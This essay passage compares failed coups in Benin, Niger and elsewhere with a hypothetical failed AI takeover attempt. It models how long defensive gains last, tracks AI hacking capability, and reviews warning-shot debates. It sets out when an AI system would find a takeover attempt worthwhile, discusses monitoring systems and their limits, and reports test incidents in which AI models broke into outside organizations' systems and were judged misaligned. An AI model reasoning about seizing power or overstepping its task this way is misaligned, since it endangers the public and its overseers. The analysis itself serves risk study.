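Patrice Talon of Benin left office less than six months after surviving a coup attempt, but not because of it. On 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri announced on national television that they had taken power. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bénin : un an après, retour sur la tentative de coup d’État* (2026) recounts that the station repeated their message for several minutes before the signal went dead. The interior minister then announced on television that the coup had failed, and loyal troops regained control with air support from Nigeria and help from France.

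Talon stepped down on 24 May 2026 after reaching his two-term limit. His successor, Romuald Wadagni, had been his finance minister and was already the ruling coalition's candidate before the coup attempt. A study that counted every exit from office as a defeat would show Talon losing power soon after a failed coup, although the handover went as planned.

Tigri was still at large a year after the attempt, according to allAfrica's *Bénin* (2026). The authorities had arrested about 80 people, including Tigri's brother, a former minister, and a former defense minister who denies any involvement. They had also issued about 20 warrants but carried out none. *Bénin : la traque des suspects du putsch manqué se poursuit* (Tognon, 2026) reports that the military republished its wanted list in July and offered a reward. Wadagni has therefore inherited the threat of another attempt by Tigri, though Tigri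 would now need new allies inside the army.

In Niger, General Tchiani was still in power in the autumn of 2026 after defeating the coup attempt of 28 and 29 August. The rebels were mostly young soldiers who had been fighting jihadist groups and appear to have been angry about mounting deaths in their ranks. About a week earlier, an attack in the south had reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reports that the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them and held out at the main air base until Russian forces intervened on the ground and from the air.

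Two weeks later, Tchiani replaced the head of the armed forces, Moussa Salaou Barmou, without giving a reason, according to Associated Press' *Niger's junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026). Security forces also arrested dozens of soldiers. In allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), Moussa Traoure argues that a reshuffle among generals doesn't help soldiers who lack ammunition and reinforcements. Traoure adds that the presidential guard, which Tchiani commanded for twelve years, gets the best equipment and the safest postings. If so, the guard's privileges might give other soldiers a reason to want a coup, even though the guard protects him from one.

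Ibrahim Traoré of Burkina Faso is a less certain example, because his government says it uncovered the plot of January 2026 before anyone acted. The government accused Paul-Henri Damiba, the exiled military ruler whom Traoré had overthrown in 2022, of helping to organize it, and Togo extradited him that month. Traoré apparently still had reason to worry about his colleagues. By July, the long absence of two powerful junta members had led to rumors of a split. Traoré responded that "there can't be two captains on one ship", according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso* (2026).

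### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out Burkina Faso because there was no confirmed overt attempt.

| Leader and attempts | What happened to the plotters | Did their grievance and means remain? | How the leader left office | Did the regime outlast the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaddafi, Libya, 1975, 1980, 1993 | Purged | New groups had both | Civil war, 2011 | No |
| Stevens, Sierra Leone, 1971 | Leader executed, Temne officers purged | Grievance probably, but few means | Retired, 1985 | Yes, until 1992 |
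| Boumédiène, Algeria, 1967 | Leader fled, allies purged | Few means inside the army | Died, 1978 | Yes |
| Kérékou, Benin, 1975 | Imprisoned or sentenced to death | Means much reduced | Lost election, 1991 | No |
| Akuffo, Ghana, May 1979 | Leader imprisoned | Both | Coup, June 1979 | Yes, for under four months |
| Pérez, Venezuela, 1992 | First leader imprisoned | Both, until at least November | Suspended, 1993 | Yes, but Chávez later replaced it |
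| Aquino, Philippines, 1986 to 1989 | Mild punishment at first, leader later escaped | Both | End of term, 1992 | Yes |
| Talon, Benin, 2025 | About 80 arrests, leader at large | Unclear | End of term, 2026 | Yes |
| Tchiani, Niger, 2026 | Dozens arrested | Grievance certainly, means probably | Still in office | Not yet known |

Catching the chief plotter did not prevent another attempt if other soldiers had the same complaint and kept their weapons. Rawlings and Chávez were both in prison when the next attempt began. Boumédiène and Stevens went further and weakened the organizations the plotters had used. Boumédiène abolished Algeria's general staff, and Stevens disarmed much of Sierra Leone's army. These measures probably helped them stay in office, although both were also dictators who could do so without winning a fair election. Aquino completed her term without taking either measure.

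Disarming the army is much harder during a war. The officers who overthrew Momoh in 1992 and the soldiers who rebelled against Tchiani in 2026 came from the front, where their governments needed them armed. Tchiani can move or punish one battalion, but he can't disarm everyone who is angry about the war without making it harder to fight the jihadists.

Several of these leaders also relied on foreign forces. East German advisers helped Gaddafi in 1980, Guinean soldiers guarded Stevens, American jets helped Aquino, and Nigeria intervened in Benin in 2025 and Russia in Niger in 2026. Officers learn less about their own army's loyalty when a coup fails because of foreign help than when local troops defeat it alone. Anyone planning another attempt in Benin or Niger has to guess whether the same foreign government would intervene again, and its willingness to do so could change even if nothing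 changes inside the army.

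## What the coup record implies for a society that has repelled an AI takeover attempt

An AI takeover attempt is an effort by an AI system, acting against human control, to seize decisive power over a society. None is on record. If people ever defeat one, some will conclude that society is now harder to seize, because it has won once and knows what to look for. Others will conclude that the attempt exposed a weakness and that the next one will be worse. The hundreds of failed coups on record are a reasonable way to test both ideas, but each finding applies to AI takeover attempts only under certain conditions.

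### The right comparison

A society that has repelled an AI takeover attempt corresponds to the country in the coup data rather than to the leader who survived. Its concern is whether any AI system later seizes power, so the closest match is a country's later risk of a successful coup by anyone. If the government that defeated the AI system then lost an election, that loss would not make society less safe, just as Talon's departure on schedule did not mean that plotters had taken power in Benin.

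This rules out much of the evidence on survivors. Easton and Siverson's finding about severe purges concerns how long autocrats stay in office, which is weak evidence of whether the country is safe after they leave. Koga's estimate is more relevant because she studied removal by a later coup, but she too followed each dictator only until he left office.

A country can recover from a successful coup. Ghana had several and has had elected governments since 1993. A successful AI takeover might be permanent, so a society would need to prevent every attempt from succeeding.

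### Removing the attacker

A government that defeats a coup can arrest the plotters, which keeps them from commanding troops while they are in prison. Arrests don't always work, as Rawlings's return showed, but they usually remove at least some of the people who were willing to act.

Removing an AI system would be harder to verify. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the system. Shutting down the system that attacked is enough only if no copy survives elsewhere.

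Other systems may also catch up quickly. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, found that the best open-weight model for cyberattacks trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't recall it. If a closed system attempted a takeover and failed, freely available systems might match its hacking ability within a year.

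Another system would need a reason to attack as well as the ability. Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if advanced AI systems are much alike, whether the first one is aligned (has the aims its developers intended) will largely predict whether later ones are. A takeover attempt by one system would then mean that the others were probably misaligned too, as if a coup plotter's entire class at the military academy shared his views.

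The failure of a takeover attempt might be mildly reassuring about the aims of the other AI systems. Systems with the same aims and abilities would probably act together or not at all, and a joint attempt would be harder to defeat. If only one system attacked, the others may have had different aims, though they may also have shared its aims and expected it to lose.

### Deterring other systems

Officers who see a coup fail may decide that the government is stronger than they thought. A failed AI takeover attempt would deter other AI systems in the same way only if they learned of the failure, expected to fail too, and had something to lose.

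Suppose that a system gains G from a successful takeover and loses L from a failed one, both compared with not trying. If p is its chance of success, attacking pays when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p / (1 − p) > L / G

If an AI system stands to lose as much from a failed takeover as it could gain from a successful one, it should attack only if its chances are better than even. If it stands to lose a tenth as much, a 10 percent chance is enough. Developers routinely replace their models, and a system that expects to be replaced in six months may have very little to lose. Similarly, in Boix and Svolik's model, punishment stops deterring an ally who thinks he will lose everything even if he stays loyal.

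*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that peaceful coexistence can be stable only if an AI system stands to lose by fighting. The paper also cites results showing that verifying a system's incentives is, in general, computationally intractable. People who had just defeated one system might therefore be unable to tell whether they had deterred the others.

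A long quiet period would not show that the danger had passed, because an AI system might be waiting until it was stronger. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a story on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of taking comfort from such a period. Demons plan to bring in ten million human servants and give them super-strength. One demon isn't worried about a revolt because the demons have stopped every past escape attempt and nobody has tried for months, but the humans they stopped were much weaker.

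Later AI systems could learn from a failed takeover attempt even if the system that made it no longer existed. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which would include news reports and investigations of the attempt. Publishing the details would help defenders everywhere but also teach later systems why the attempt failed. Officers learn from failed coups in a similar way, although most don't have access to the full investigation.

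### Reforming the defenses

The coup evidence is more encouraging about reform, since De Bruin found that coups succeed less often where there are rival security forces. The closest AI equivalent is probably to have separate systems monitor one another. But a monitoring system has no privileges to defend, as a presidential guard does, and so no built-in reason to side with humans. This protection works only if the monitoring system's aims differ from the attacker's.

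Reform may also leave the underlying weakness in place. Much of the coup trap seems to reflect how prone to coups countries already were, and defeating one attempt does not fix poverty or weak civilian institutions. For AI, the equivalent weakness would be that developers don't know how to give systems the aims they intend.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this weakness would persist. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast AI developers with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the misbehavior becomes rare, without finding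 out exactly what caused it.

### How long a one-time gain lasts

Even if reforms work, attackers may become capable enough to overcome them. A simple model shows how quickly this could happen. It uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20 percent chance of success means odds of 0.25.

Suppose that a second AI takeover attempt would have a 20 percent chance of success without any reforms. Society hardens its defenses and divides the odds by four, which lowers the chance to about 6 percent. Meanwhile, growing AI capability triples the odds every year. After t years they are:

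Odds = 0.25 × 3^t / 4

They return to 0.25 when 3^t = 4, so the gain lasts:

t = ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years

After about fifteen months, society is as easy to seize as it was when it defeated the first attempt, but the reforms still help. Three years on, an attempt has a 63 percent chance of success with them and an 87 percent chance without them.

The next table shows how many years the gain lasts with other numbers.

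| Reforms divide the odds by | Odds grow 1.5 times a year | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Reforms that divide the odds by 100 instead of 10 make the gain last only twice as long. Slowing the attackers helps more, at least in the middle of the table. If the odds multiply by 1.5 each year instead of by 3, the gain lasts 2.7 times as long.

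Coups and AI takeovers probably differ most in how quickly attackers become more capable. The officers who plot next year's coup have roughly the same tanks as last year's plotters, so the benefit of defeating a coup could last for years. Koga's estimate, which is very uncertain, is that defeating a coup divides a dictator's odds of a later one by about 2.1. If AI attackers' odds tripled every year, that gain would be gone in about eight months.

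The model's growth rate has to be net of improvements in defense. Defenders can use AI too, for instance to find and repair software flaws before an attacker does. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, the odds stop growing and the gain lasts.

More frequent attempts can also cancel the gain from making each one less likely to succeed. Four independent attempts in a year, each with a 6 percent chance of success, have about a 22 percent chance of producing at least one success, slightly more than a single attempt at 20 percent. A coup needs many people to risk their lives, which limits how often anyone tries. AI systems might try more often if each attempt requires little effort or risk.

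### When one victory is enough

A society needs to survive every later attempt, not just the next one. The table below assumes one independent attempt at the end of each year and the same starting odds of 0.25.

| After the first attempt fails | Chance of a takeover within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No reforms, odds triple each year | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Odds divided by 4, then triple each year | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
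| Odds divided by 100, then triple each year | 53% | Over 99.9% |
| Odds divided by 4, then stay level | 26% | 45% |
| Odds divided by 4, then halve each year | 6% | 6% |

Nobody knows the starting odds that an attempt would succeed, or whether there would be an attempt every year, so these figures are not forecasts. But the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If attempts continue and their odds of success keep growing, any one-time reform eventually fails. Even if the odds stay constant, an attempt eventually succeeds.

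The danger stays limited if the odds keep shrinking by the same factor. If they are multiplied each year by a number r below 1, the total chance of a takeover can't exceed the odds of the first new attempt divided by 1 − r, however long the series goes on. In the last row, that limit is 0.031 / (1 − 0.5), or about 6 percent.

Defeating one attempt could therefore prevent all later ones in only a few ways. It might lead people to stop building systems capable of an attempt and to secure or destroy the existing ones. It might start a lasting defense program that improves faster than attackers do. Or it might lead developers to learn how to give AI systems the aims they intend, so that no capable system tries to take over.

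A limit on AI capability would also help, but only partly. If the odds of an attempt succeeding tripled each year for two more years and then stopped growing, they would rise ninefold. Reforms that divided those odds by ten would leave society slightly harder to seize than before the attempt, though each further attempt would still carry some risk.

### How fast attackers are improving

Nobody has measured how quickly the odds of an AI takeover are changing. The best available data are about hacking, which would be only one part of an attempt, but they suggest that a growth factor of three is not unreasonably high.

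The AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete reliably, measured by the time human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means growing to about 2.8 times as long each year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or growth to 5.9 times as long each year, and two later models did much better than that trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate from the firm Lyptus Research, a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

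If the odds of a takeover grew in proportion to task length, two doublings of task length would cancel reforms that had cut the odds to a quarter. Two doublings would take 16 months at the Institute's older estimate and just over 9 months at its newer one. Assuming proportional growth is a large assumption, because a system could become four times better at hacking and still have no way to control an army.

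Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that this OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The odds of solving a challenge rose from 0.18 to 0.61, a factor of about 3.5. If defenders had cut the odds of success on these challenges to a quarter, this one new model would have undone most of that improvement.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the clearest example of hardening that didn't last. In April 2026, the first AI model completed the Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

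*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run cost $168. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The jump from no successes to complete success also suggests that progress may be less smooth than the model assumes, so a defense could look solid until one new system defeats it.

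The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Real defenders can also change their methods during an attack. Peter Haigh argues in the National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in these capabilities changes the risk calculation for every organization. If organizations respond, the net growth rate will be lower than the rate for offense alone.

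### How developers have responded to real incidents

There is some evidence on how quickly developers fix problems after AI systems cause real harm. The AI company Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests, and it later found a fourth incident.

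Each of these incidents happened during a hacking exercise, after a setup error had left the model connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports that it found no coordination between AI agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents were not takeover attempts, so they are useful only as evidence about how a developer responds.

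The company's understanding of the incidents changed substantially within weeks. In July it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favored carrying on and had been willing to do harm to complete their tasks. Governments face similar confusion after coups, as in the dispute over whether Niger had suffered a mutiny or a coup attempt. Reforms based on the first explanation may address the wrong problem.

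Anthropic's first search also missed the fourth incident, which happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A takeover attempt would presumably be easier to notice, but investigators might need a similar search to find out whether other systems had been involved.

A month after the first disclosure, Anthropic announced reforms in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), including closer monitoring, more secure test environments and stricter requirements for outside testers. In the company's simulation of the most serious incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did similar things about 30 percent of the time.

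That is about a ninefold improvement in the odds, larger than the hardening in the model. However, the figure measures how often a system misbehaves, not how likely an attack is to succeed, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result outside a simulation. Anthropic also found no single root cause for the faulty reasoning, and one of its new monitoring methods would still have missed the most serious incident. It seems able to reduce a problem quickly without fully understanding it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

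### Whether a failed takeover would bring lasting defenses

Writers on AI risk have argued for years about "warning shots", alarming events that stop short of catastrophe. A failed takeover attempt would be an extreme example. In the model's terms, these writers disagree partly about whether such an event would only strengthen defenses once or also slow the growth of dangerous capability.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a major disaster caused by an AI laboratory would lead to serious restrictions. It rejects the common objection that governments did little to prevent future pandemics after COVID. One commenter credits the post with showing that this comparison mixes up natural and man-made disasters. The history of nuclear power offers some support for the distinction. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum,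 a year after the Chernobyl accident, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990.

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, takes the opposite view. He treats COVID as a practice run. The pandemic killed millions of people, and very few researchers had a stake in gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Yet governments did not come close to banning the research worldwide. He thinks restricting AI would be far harder, because enormous economic interests favor rushing ahead.

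A reply to Soares lists cases in which governments did act forcefully, including their responses to the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug and their tracking of dangerous asteroids. It suggests that governments respond better when harm is sudden, when it threatens decision-makers personally and when workable options already exist. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* similarly says that an event should be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. A failed takeover would probably be visceral and sudden, but it would be timely only if governments had enough time to respond before a more capable system tried again.

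Another commenter defends Soares by arguing that AI is a harder problem than any of those, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. That standard seems too strict if the aim is only to buy time, but the objection is fair if one victory has to prevent all later attempts.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a clear disaster would almost certainly come from a relatively weak AI system, since a much more capable one would not make clumsy mistakes. People might then wrongly conclude, for example, that they need more capable AI to defend themselves. If so, a failed attempt could speed up development of the capabilities that make the next one dangerous. A forceful reaction may also be misdirected. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States responded to September 11 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq.

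The speed of the response matters as much as its strength. One commenter on Soares's post says campaigners normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years. If attackers' odds tripled annually, they would grow 729-fold in six years. Governments can move much faster in a crisis; the United States enacted the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after September 11. But officials had drafted many of its provisions before the attacks, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to prepare a response before any warning shot.
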